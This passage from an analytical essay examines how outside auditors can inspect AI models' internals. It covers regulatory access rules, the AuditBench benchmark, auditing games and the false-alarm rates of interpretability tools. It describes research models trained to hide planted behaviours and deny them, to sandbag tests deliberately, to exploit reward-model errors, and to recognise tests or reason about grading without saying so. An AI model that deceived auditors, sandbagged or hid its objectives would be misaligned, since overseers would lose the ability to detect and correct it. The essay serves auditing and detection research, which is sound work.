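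The article doesn't mention weights or activations, but the Commission's draft rules for applying it listed model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and access to inspect and modify, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 and covers the technical means by which providers must grant access, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The article's wording seems broad enough for an expert appointed by the Commission to ask for activations, but it gives no such right to an auditor working for a customer or an insurer.

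According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, full enforcement starts in August 2026 for new models and in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's global annual turnover.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers outside evaluators directly, but only for companies that have signed it. It calls for "appropriate" access and, for most evaluations, at least 20 business days. Appropriate access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, which Charnock and colleagues match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On that reading, a signatory could comply without giving an auditor access to any activations. Apollo Research notes that the Code's idea of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators includes activations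 where appropriate, and it wants official guidelines to extend this to outside evaluators.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't give outside auditors a right to access a model's internals. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators. The RAISE Act also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports.

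In November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google or Meta. That wording lets each company decide whether testers see anything beyond the model's answers.

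### Four ways to reach the internals

Developers can give auditors access to a model's internals while keeping the weights on site. The simplest way is to have auditors work on the premises, as nuclear inspectors do. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. An on-site auditor can follow an unexpected reading from one layer to another and ask staff about the architecture. Coverity's engineers seldom got that kind of help from staff.

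The auditor's tool also has to run inside the developer's network, and the developer will want to know what data it sends out. This could be a problem for Silico, whose agent appears to run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an auditor used Silico on a Google model, the agent's requests might send details of that model to a competitor, unless the installation kept those requests inside Google's network.

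A remote interface would let auditors work without visiting the developer's site. Casper and colleagues describe a version that lets auditors run any white-box method on the developer's servers without copying the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For a narrow claim, the interface could return only probe scores, which take up far less space than activations and reveal much less, but an auditor who sees only scores can't investigate why one is strange. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was also still an open research problem when Casper and colleagues wrote.

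A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer's hardware where the developer's model and the auditor's tests can run together without either party reading the other's material. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with software from OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, but Brundage and colleagues report that they had tested them only on small systems outside production. Charnock and colleagues add that all parties still have to be online at the same time.

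The developer could also run the auditor's tool and send back the results. This is inexpensive and exposes almost nothing, but the auditor has to trust that the developer used the right version of the tool on the right model and returned every result. Even an honest developer may be careless. Bessey and colleagues found that the build engineers who ran their tool often cared only that it finished without an error message and had little interest in fixing code it could not parse. The auditor would at least need complete logs, a count of the inputs the tool failed to process, and a way to confirm that the model it examined is the one customers use.

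## How often the tools find planted problems

An auditor who gets access to a model's internals still needs to know how often the tools find real problems. Nobody has a list of an ordinary language model's flaws to check a tool's findings against. Researchers therefore plant a flaw by training it into a test model. They give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is and count how often the investigators find it.

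### How AuditBench works

The most extensive of these tests included Goodfire's published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, described above. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in many replies. Others appear only in particular situations. For example, one version has only praise for users who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

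The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents describing tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning or a stronger method called KTO. There were 56 models in total, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession.

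The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any were right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

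Allowing ten guesses per run is generous, because one right guess is enough for the run to count as a success. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs could still be wrong in 19 out of 20 guesses. Some of the planted behaviours, such as flattery, are ones that anyone would suspect in a chatbot, so an agent could guess them without much evidence. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the scores can't show how often an agent would report one in a model that has none.

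### What the investigator found

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- **Text completion (58.0%)** gives the target a piece of raw text, with no chat formatting, and lets it continue.
- **User sampling (53.2%)** has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- **Prefilling (51.6%)** forces the target's reply to begin with chosen words.

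In these versions, a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and the investigator receives all the results. When the investigator wrote the inputs itself, the same three techniques scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. The improvement seems to have come from the number and variety of inputs.

The 58.0% success rate for text completion is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the successes came from document-trained models. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs when those models had the weaker training against confession and in 82.6% when they had the stronger. The average for the conversation-trained models must have been about 31%, which is below what chat alone achieved across the whole set. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw will tend to produce another one when given raw text to continue, but few real models will have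 had similar training.

Five of the tools were white-box. Besides Goodfire's SAE and an activation oracle, there was the logit lens, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. The other two were forms of steering. One pushed the model towards honesty, and the other pushed it towards the state it is in when a prefilled reply makes it start confessing. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

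| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average effect of the white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points, from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than one point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

Honesty steering, which scored only 22.3% overall, pulls these averages down. The other four tools averaged about 51% on the easiest group of models and probably scored close to chat alone on the two hardest groups. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger training, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

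Goodfire's SAE gave little benefit on any type of model. It helped most on a document-trained model that expressed scepticism whenever a user brought up specific AI legislation. The investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The SAE had shown features for AI governance and for criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the pattern emerged. But on the same model, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with either prefilling or text completion. The researchers had also tuned their tools, including the SAE's filters, on a set of 12 models that included this one, so the gain might have been smaller on a model they hadn't used for tuning.

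The test may understate how useful the SAE is. Unlike the auditor with the business plan, the agent couldn't choose which text to run the SAE on. It received a fixed list of the features that were active on 50 general prompts, after two rounds of automatic filtering. A model that flatters only Anthropic's researchers is unlikely to activate relevant features when the prompt is a general question about its goals. AuditBench therefore tested one way of giving an agent the output of Goodfire's SAE, and an auditor who can choose the text might do better.

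### Why useful evidence went unused

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without the agent, by checking whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

One problem is that agents don't make full use of good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text completion, the agent never called it. Agents that could prefill the target's response often started it with words the target would probably have used anyway, which reveals nothing.

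Tools can also distract the agents. Some agents received summaries from Petri, an automated system that plays out test scenarios with a model. These agents identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. However, their success on a model that withholds information to protect animals fell from 60 runs to 37, and their overall score was 30.9%, lower than with no extra tool. They relied on the summaries and questioned the target about a third as often. Honesty steering hurt performance more because steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the agents then investigated it.

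The last explanation is that recognising evidence for a known flaw is much easier than working out the flaw from the evidence. One model hard-coded the expected outputs of programming tests that it couldn't pass. The SAE found a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Anyone who already knew the flaw would have seen the connection at once. This is a reason to distrust vendor demonstrations that show a feature activating on a known problem.

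Human investigators have had the same difficulty. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four people had to decide which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using deception probes, but classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three normal models. One of those three was an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger.

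The probes had picked out the model that the team missed. It scored high for deception on many of the tests, more consistently than any other model. But the probes also responded to harmless habits in other models, such as a fondness for double negatives. The team couldn't establish that the probes were measuring deception, so it left their results out of its verdict. Taylor and colleagues later concluded that looking more closely at which words triggered the probes would have justified more confidence, though probably not enough to be conclusive.

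In a second phase, the team had 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example raised the missed model's scores so much that the team caught it. That brought the total to two right out of five, about as many as coin tosses would get. The test was hard because the people who built the models were trying to fool the investigators, and one team's results on five models can't establish a detection rate. The researchers tried SAEs only after the blind phases, when they knew the answers. The SAEs revealed some suspicious features, but it was unclear whether the team could have used them without making more false accusations.

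Results were better in an earlier game, in which Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of four blinded human teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success depended crucially on access to the training data, which included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. Outside evaluators seldom have that access, so the result is a poor guide to what they could do today.

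### When the internals give a model away

Smaller experiments show more clearly when a model's activations contain the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret but deny knowing it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A small auditor model then read one exchange, with or without a tool's output, and guessed the secret. When the trained model was answering ordinary requests, the logit lens and SAEs clearly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Readings from the original model, which had no secret, generally didn't help, so the information came from the trained model's activations.

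The internals were less useful when someone asked about the secret directly. A model can refuse such a question without using what it knows, in which case its activations don't reveal the secret. Auditors should therefore read activations while the model does a task where the suspected flaw would matter. Here too, black-box methods did best, with prefilling and user sampling exposing the instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time.

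White-box tools have a much bigger advantage when the auditor can compare two versions of a model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared a fine-tuned model with its original by running both on 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the fine-tuning and subtracting one set of activations from the other. The researchers averaged the differences across texts at each of the first five token positions and converted the averages into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary".

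An agent with this information named the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, despite having ten times as many exchanges with the models. Few auditors could use the method, because they would need the version of the model from before the suspect training. A larger problem is that the traces seem to come from how researchers build test models. Training on thousands of examples about one subject pushes the activations constantly in one direction. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade was higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no trace.

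This may partly explain AuditBench's pattern. Half of its training conversations were ordinary, and the white-box tools gave almost no help on the models trained with those conversations. Cywiński and colleagues found in an earlier draft that their white-box tools did unrealistically well on one model, and they corrected this by adding unrelated chat to its training.

Test models can also make a tool look worse than it is. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 19 versions of a small model with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on versions that had kept more of the original model's abilities. The lens's performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the versions' scores on a general knowledge test. If the training that plants a flaw also damages the model, a tool may fail on that model but work on an undamaged one. It is therefore hard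 to tell whether a benchmark overstates or understates a tool's ability without checking how the test models were made.

### Newer tools and a stronger investigator

AuditBench's models are based on a 2024 Llama, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark came out. Better tools have since raised some of the scores. Honesty steering had been the worst tool in the benchmark, but Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, rebuilt it to change an activation only when that activation falls on the dishonest side of a boundary. Steering of this kind doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench. A poor score is evidence about the implementation tested, and I'd apply the same caution to the SAE's score and to whatever a vendor releases next.

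Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, took another approach. They trained a small addition to a model's weights that makes the model describe behaviours it has learned. Agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. (This isn't comparable with the 58.0% above. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the training data of many of their models, retrained them and repeated all the experiments, and the 53% probably comes from before the correction.)

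The adapter also helped distinguish the underperforming models that the human team had failed to identify. With the adapter, those models mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that weren't underperforming.

An outside auditor would struggle to make one of these adapters. The researchers first had to train about 600 versions of the same original model, each with a known behaviour. The adapter also works best on behaviours that a model learned after it was copied from that original. In a test with two behaviours, the adapted models described them in 22% and 26% of responses when the behaviour was new, but in only 8% and 10% when the original already had it. An auditor examining a developer's finished model would usually face the second case.

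A stronger investigator doesn't seem to make SAEs much more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of the reward-exploiting model from the game that human teams had mostly won. Their standard was stricter than AuditBench's because the agent's report had to identify the root cause, which was that the model had learned about errors in reward models and was exploiting them. SAEs didn't reliably improve the results, whatever other tools the agent had. They showed features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes (which the model adds because the reward model supposedly rewards it), but none for the idea that connected the habits.

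The SAE's training data probably explains this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same documents as the model and failed with one trained without them. The general-purpose SAE a vendor would supply is closer to the one that failed.

Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, did better. Agents using them sometimes found the root cause without access to the training data, even though the autoencoders hadn't been trained on the incriminating documents. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times the baseline rate. Even so, an auditor would have missed the cause in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model described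 some of its individual biases but never mentioned reward models.

Among these agents, those that could search only the early training data did better than those that could search all of it. The agents with all the data assumed that the problem came from the later stages of training and mostly looked there, but the incriminating documents were in the early data. This is another example of the tool-to-agent gap, in this case with a more capable agent.

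### From planted flaws to real ones

All of these rates are for planted flaws. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of how to evaluate explanations of model behaviour, notes it is unclear whether the gains carry over to behaviours that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that natural flaws may be harder to find, because ordinary training could spread them more widely through a model.

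A model may show its planted behaviour so weakly that a tool can hardly be blamed for missing it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) filtered the smaller Qwen models that accompany AuditBench by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour, and used seven of them. Anyone who reuses the smaller models should repeat this check. The main AuditBench results don't rest on these Qwen models, and all of the Llama versions showed their behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

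Kane and colleagues also tested their own method on flaws that nobody had planted. They train a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measure how quickly the model learns it, since a model that already has the tendency should learn faster. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was known to sometimes claim it had run code when it hadn't. For this behaviour, training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. This is encouraging, but the auditor must already suspect the behaviour and have permission to train the model. The researchers also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

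The best examples of white-box tools finding real flaws come from developers auditing their own models. Anthropic noticed that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the activations suggested that the model kept representing the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to check the training data, where they found English translations of prompts paired with replies still in the original language. During the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the same method showed that the model was reasoning about how its work would be graded without stating that reasoning.

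In both cases a tool produced a useful lead. In the Russian case the proof then came from the training data, and an outside auditor with the same reading but no access to that data would have had only a plausible explanation. The descriptions also contain errors, sometimes including invented details about the text the model is reading, so the researchers trust broad themes that recur over several tokens more than any specific claim.

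The method also missed some test awareness when Anthropic measured whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was being tested. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in each of 10 of the 16 sets of tests, including seven in which the model never said it thought it was being tested. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the method detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the sampled tokens mostly missed the passage where the model said it.

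That miss came to light only because the model had written down its suspicion. Anthropic has no such record to check its tools against for flaws that a model never mentions. Its published cases are the ones in which the tools found something, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

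## False alarms and the auditor's trust

AuditBench measured how often tools help find planted flaws, but before accusing anyone, an auditor also needs to know how often the tools report flaws in a sound model. Companies that sold static analyzers found that false reports led customers to stop reading the tools' output.

### How programmers lost trust

Bessey and colleagues write that Coverity easily ran into problems when more than 30% of its reports were false. Programmers ignored the tool, and real errors got lost among the false ones. Programmers also became quicker to dismiss complicated reports, including correct ones, which lowered their opinion of the tool further. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false reports in its established checks. When it had to choose, it usually preferred making fewer false reports to finding more errors.

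Customers also tended to dismiss the tool if the first three or so reports were false. Obviously silly mistakes were especially damaging, because the person who had pushed for the purchase often had an enemy in the company who could ridicule the mistakes.

Some of the reports that programmers called false were true. Coverity once flagged a loop that could never run, and the programmer replied that a loop always runs at least once. Another programmer insisted, even after a heated argument, that the C standard allows writing one position past the end of an array, which it doesn't.

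Coverity responded by dropping checks that it couldn't explain to users. For many years it didn't report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. These errors weren't very hard to find, but many users couldn't follow the explanations. The company kept using sophisticated analysis to remove false reports, because users never saw those reports and didn't need to understand why they were removed. Much of an SAE's output would fail Coverity's standard of being explainable to users, because a reader has to accept that one direction in a space of 8,192 dimensions means flattery and can't retrace the steps that led to the label.

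For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Johnson, Song and colleagues (2013) interviewed 20 developers and heard similar complaints. Nineteen felt that many tools don't explain enough about what is wrong, why it matters and what to do instead. Fourteen complained about how tools present their output, though some of the developers thought they could put up with many false warnings if the presentation were better. The sample was small and included only people who had already used such tools.

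### Google's limit

Google judges a warning by what the programmer does with it. Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues (2015), in *Tricorder*, describe a platform that posts warnings as comments on code under review. They call a warning an "effective false positive" if the programmer chooses not to act on it. A mistaken warning that prompts someone to make the code more readable doesn't count as one, but a correct warning that nobody understands does. Google estimates the rate for each analyzer from the buttons that programmers click:

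```
not-useful rate = "Not useful" / ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix")
```

In 2015, Google put an analyzer on probation at a rate of 10% and could switch it off immediately above 25%. The rate for the whole platform was about 5%. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a stricter rule: the team disables any analyzer above 10% until its author improves it. Compiler checks are allowed no effective false positives, because they stop programmers from building the program. One of the paper's co-authors originally picked the 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", but it seemed to suit programmers and matched the limits at other companies.

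Clicks are a better measure of whether a warning annoys programmers than of whether it is correct. A programmer who ignores a warning may not click anything, and one who believes a false warning may click "Please fix". Auditors therefore can't use Google's definition of a false alarm as it stands, because a finding can be false even if the auditee's staff accept it.

Google's experience shows that better wording can reduce apparent false alarms. For one analyzer, 75% of the bug reports that programmers filed came from misreading its messages. Another check warned about surplus arguments to a text-formatting function, and about once a week someone complained that the warning was wrong, though it was right every time. The complaints stopped when the team rewrote the message to say which placeholder the function accepts. For this reason, Google counts a misunderstood warning as a false one.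 In an SAE, a feature's label serves as the message, and a vendor could improve it without retraining anything.

### One name for two rates

In static analysis research, "false-positive rate" usually means the fraction of a tool's reports that are wrong. In statistics, it means the fraction of sound cases that the tool flags. A tool can flag only a small fraction of sound cases and still be wrong in most of its reports.

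Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 checks, of which 100 concern real problems. The tool catches half of the real problems and flags 10% of the sound cases:

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 810 |

Of the 140 reports, 90 (64%) are wrong. With 50 true reports, the auditor can have at most 21 false ones without exceeding 30%, the level at which Coverity's troubles began. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 2.4%. The rate would have to be about 1.4% to meet Coverity's 20% target and about 0.6% to meet Google's 10% limit.

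The general formula is:

```
false-report share = a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + d p)
```

Here a is the false-alarm rate (the fraction of problem-free cases the tool flags), d is the fraction of real problems it catches, and p is the fraction of cases with a real problem. If only 10 of the 1,000 checks concerned real problems, the same tool would give 5 true reports and 99 false ones, so 95% of its reports would be wrong. A vendor can measure a and d on test models, but p depends on the model under audit, and nobody knows it in advance. A vendor's promise that only 10% of the tool's reports are wrong is therefore unreliable unless the auditor's cases resemble the vendor's.

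Confusing the two rates also makes published figures hard to compare. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) reports a rate of over 92% for four scanners combined on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of small Java programs with known answers. This seems to be a false-alarm rate, meaning that nearly every safe program was flagged by at least one scanner. About half of the programs are vulnerable, so the false-report share could have been as low as 46%. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a false-report share of 76% for 433 warnings at the Chinese technology company Tencent. The false-report share may therefore have been higher at Tencent than on the benchmark, even though 76% is lower than 92%.

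### Who puts up with a noisy tool

Tencent's programmers still take the warnings seriously. Its analyzer scans every code change, developers review each warning, and a second reviewer checks any that the first called false. Each review takes about ten minutes, so reviewing the 328 false warnings twice would have taken about 110 hours. Du and colleagues estimate that the share of false warnings would exceed 90% if they included records they had discarded for missing code or context.

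The limits at Coverity and Google therefore aren't universal. *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?* (O'Callahan, 2017) had already noted that some groups of developers were willing to accept many false reports, at least in some domains. The lower limits still apply to people who can choose whether to use a tool. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) cites an expected maximum false positive rate of 15–20% for adoption.

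Auditors are more like Tencent's reviewers, but their leads probably take much longer to check. Suppose each lead from an interpretability tool takes one person a day. The 90 false reports in the example would then take 90 working days, more than a sixth of the time available to six people over four months. The team could manage that, but with 990 false reports it would run out of time before checking them all.

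### Sorting warnings with AI

Language models can remove many of the false warnings before a person sees them. In the best method that Du and colleagues tested, a language model uses information from static analysis about whether the program could ever follow the path in the warning. The method removed 94–98% of false warnings for at most 12 cents per warning. It reduced the share of warnings that were false from 76% to between 7% and 17%, depending on the model, but also discarded 12–25% of the real bugs.

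Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* why discarding warnings is risky. Finding one way to trigger a bug is enough to confirm it, but dismissing a warning requires ruling out every way, which a language model's plausible explanation doesn't do. They tested 200 warnings about Android drivers, of which 40 were confirmed bugs. Methods that left the decision to GPT-5.5 discarded between 11 and 18 of the 40.

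In their own method, the language model writes a small program around the suspicious code, and a conventional analyzer determines whether the error can occur there. Before using the result, the system checks the small program for common mistakes, such as restricting an input that an attacker could control. With GPT-5.5, the method removed 102 of the 160 false warnings and no confirmed bugs. But 58 false warnings remained alongside the 40 real bugs, so 59% of the warnings a programmer would see were false.

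An auditor could also have a language model sort SAE findings, but has no equivalent of the conventional analyzer, because no existing tool can prove that a flattery feature's activity is harmless. The model would have to sort them by what sounds plausible, as in the methods that dismissed real bugs.

### Measured false alarms in interpretability tools

Probes have the best figures, because researchers can set the alarm threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would raise an alarm. The probe then caught 95–99% of deceptive replies in tests where Llama 3.3 70B did things like conceal insider trading. In the example with 1,000 checks, it would give 9 false reports and at least 95 true ones, which is within Google's limit.

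The share of false reports is much higher when deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, the same probe gives at most 99 true reports and 999 false ones, so about 91% are wrong. The 1% false alarm rate also applies only to ordinary chat unrelated to deception. Honest replies about fraud, or in an unusual style, could set off the probe more often, as double negatives did in the sandbagging game. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

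Developers achieve lower rates in production. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard against harmful requests that combines probes with separate classifiers and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, it would refuse about 50 of every 100,000 ordinary requests. This is encouraging, but the figure is for a whole system that screens for harmful requests, not for a probe that detects deception. Anthropic could also measure the rate on its own traffic, which an outside auditor seldom sees. A threshold set on one kind of input may not work on another. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probe designs had difficulty generalizing from short inputs to long ones.

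For SAE features, the main risk of a false alarm comes from wrong labels. The nearest measurements are of neuron labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. The tests covered whether each neuron fired on all the texts its label described and no others, and whether changing the neuron affected how the model handled the concept. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept. Vendors label SAE features in much the same way, so these results are a reason for caution, though they don't give an error rate for any product.

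In another test, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). The features scored about as well for interpretability as those from trained models. The random networks had learned nothing, so their features probably reflect patterns in the input text. Features from trained models may still be meaningful, but a good interpretability score isn't evidence that a feature reflects something the model has learned. An auditor could run the same procedure on a randomised copy of the model and distrust any kind of finding that also turns up there.

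Steering can produce false confessions, like those that misled the agents in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even on the models that were easiest to audit, the agent scored 11 points lower with honesty steering than with chat alone. An auditor should investigate a steered confession before treating it as an admission.

Introspection adapters have something close to a published false-alarm rate. Models that weren't underperforming still mentioned deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of responses, compared with 33.0% for models that were. If 100 of 1,000 responses came from underperforming models, 81% of the mentions would be wrong. An auditor shouldn't rely on a single response, because counting mentions over many responses from the same model would separate the two groups better.

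AuditBench provides no false-alarm rate for Goodfire's SAE, the logit lens, activation oracles or steering, because it has no unaltered model to compare against. Adding the original Llama would help, but Sheshadri and colleagues note that they didn't remove its existing quirks, so an agent might report a real problem that nobody had planted. Measuring false alarms for one behaviour at a time would be easier. Only four of the 56 models have a planted loyalty to Russia's interests, for example, so researchers could count how often agents report that loyalty in the other 52. Agents have to make ten guesses, which would inflate the count, so they would need permission to report nothing.

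### When the reader is an auditor

An auditor can check a lead before publishing it. When the SAE pointed to AI policy, AuditBench's agent checked by questioning the model. A black-box tool gave a similar lead on the model that praises only Anthropic's researchers. The tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different laboratories and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions with the weaker training against confession. Both findings could be published as ordinary conversations that a second auditor can repeat, so readers wouldn't have to trust the tools that suggested them.

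Even an imperfect follow-up test would remove most false reports. Suppose it confirms 80% of the true reports in the earlier example and 5% of the false ones. About 40 of the 50 true reports and 4 or 5 of the 90 false ones would remain, so the share of false reports would drop from 64% to about 10%. This works only if the follow-up test doesn't repeat the tool's mistakes. Xiong and Zhang found that their scanners shared many false reports, and two tools that read the same activations could too. Testing the model's behaviour is therefore a better check than running a second SAE.

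Investigator agents are reasonably good at checking specific alarms. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models a function to audit and notes from a static analyzer, some of them fabricated. When a note falsely claimed that a safety check was missing, the models often looked for the check and found it, and their accuracy never fell significantly. They were far less sceptical of false assurances that code was safe. AuditBench's agents had no similarly easy way to test a steered model's confession. An alarm that a model "may be hiding something" gives an agent no specific place to look, so vendors could make false alarms easier to check by stating which behaviour the tool predicts and on which inputs.

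Some of the most valuable findings are the hardest to confirm. A model that recognises a test without saying so may give the same replies as an honest model. The auditor could try to change the model's belief about the test and see whether its behaviour changes, but if it doesn't, the tool's reading is the only evidence. Before publishing that reading as a finding, the auditor would need to know how often the tool gives the same reading on comparable models that don't recognise the test. Without that figure, it is safer to leave the reading out, though this can mean missing a real problem, as it did for the human team in the sandbagging game.

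## What a clean result proves

When the tools report nothing, an auditor has no lead to check, and one who then declares the model free of problems is assuming that the tools missed nothing. Coverity never promised its customers that. Bessey and colleagues write that their product "did not verify the absence of errors". Their field calls such a tool "unsound", meaning that it can miss a real error, whereas a sound tool reports every error of the kind it covers.

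Unsoundness, meaning that a tool can miss errors, was controversial among researchers around 2000 but has since become normal for commercial tools. Customers rarely worried about missed errors because nobody sees them. They objected when an upgrade stopped reporting a few hundred errors that the tool had already found.

### Why programmers and auditors need different tools

In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, 100 concern real problems. The tool flags 50 of these, along with 90 sound cases. The other 860 checks come back clean, but 50 of them concern real problems that the tool missed. A clean result therefore only lowers the chance of a real problem from 10% to 5.8% (50 in 860).

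With the same symbols as before (a for the false-alarm rate, d for the fraction of real problems the tool catches, and p for the fraction of cases with a real problem), the general formula is:

```
risk after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a))
```

A vendor can usually make a tool stricter or more lenient by moving the threshold for an alarm. The figures below are invented, but the trade-off is typical:

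| Setting | Real problems caught | False reports | Share of reports that are wrong | Risk after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 3 | 9% | 7.2% |
| Original | 50 | 90 | 64% | 5.8% |
| Lenient | 90 | 360 | 80% | 1.8% |

The strict setting would satisfy Google's 10% limit, and programmers would like it, but a clean result would lower the risk very little. The lenient setting is the only one of the three that lowers the risk much, but it would drive programmers away. Reducing false alarms alone hardly helps. If the original tool gave none, the risk after a clean result would still be 5.3%. To bring the risk down to 1%, the tool would have to catch about 92 of the 100 problems, but the best tool in AuditBench succeeded in 58% of runs, even with ten guesses per run.

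A clean result can also sound better than it is when problems are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 checks concerned real problems, the auditor could truthfully report that 99.4% of the clean results were correct, even though 99% of the cases had no problem to begin with.

### How Astrée proves that errors are absent

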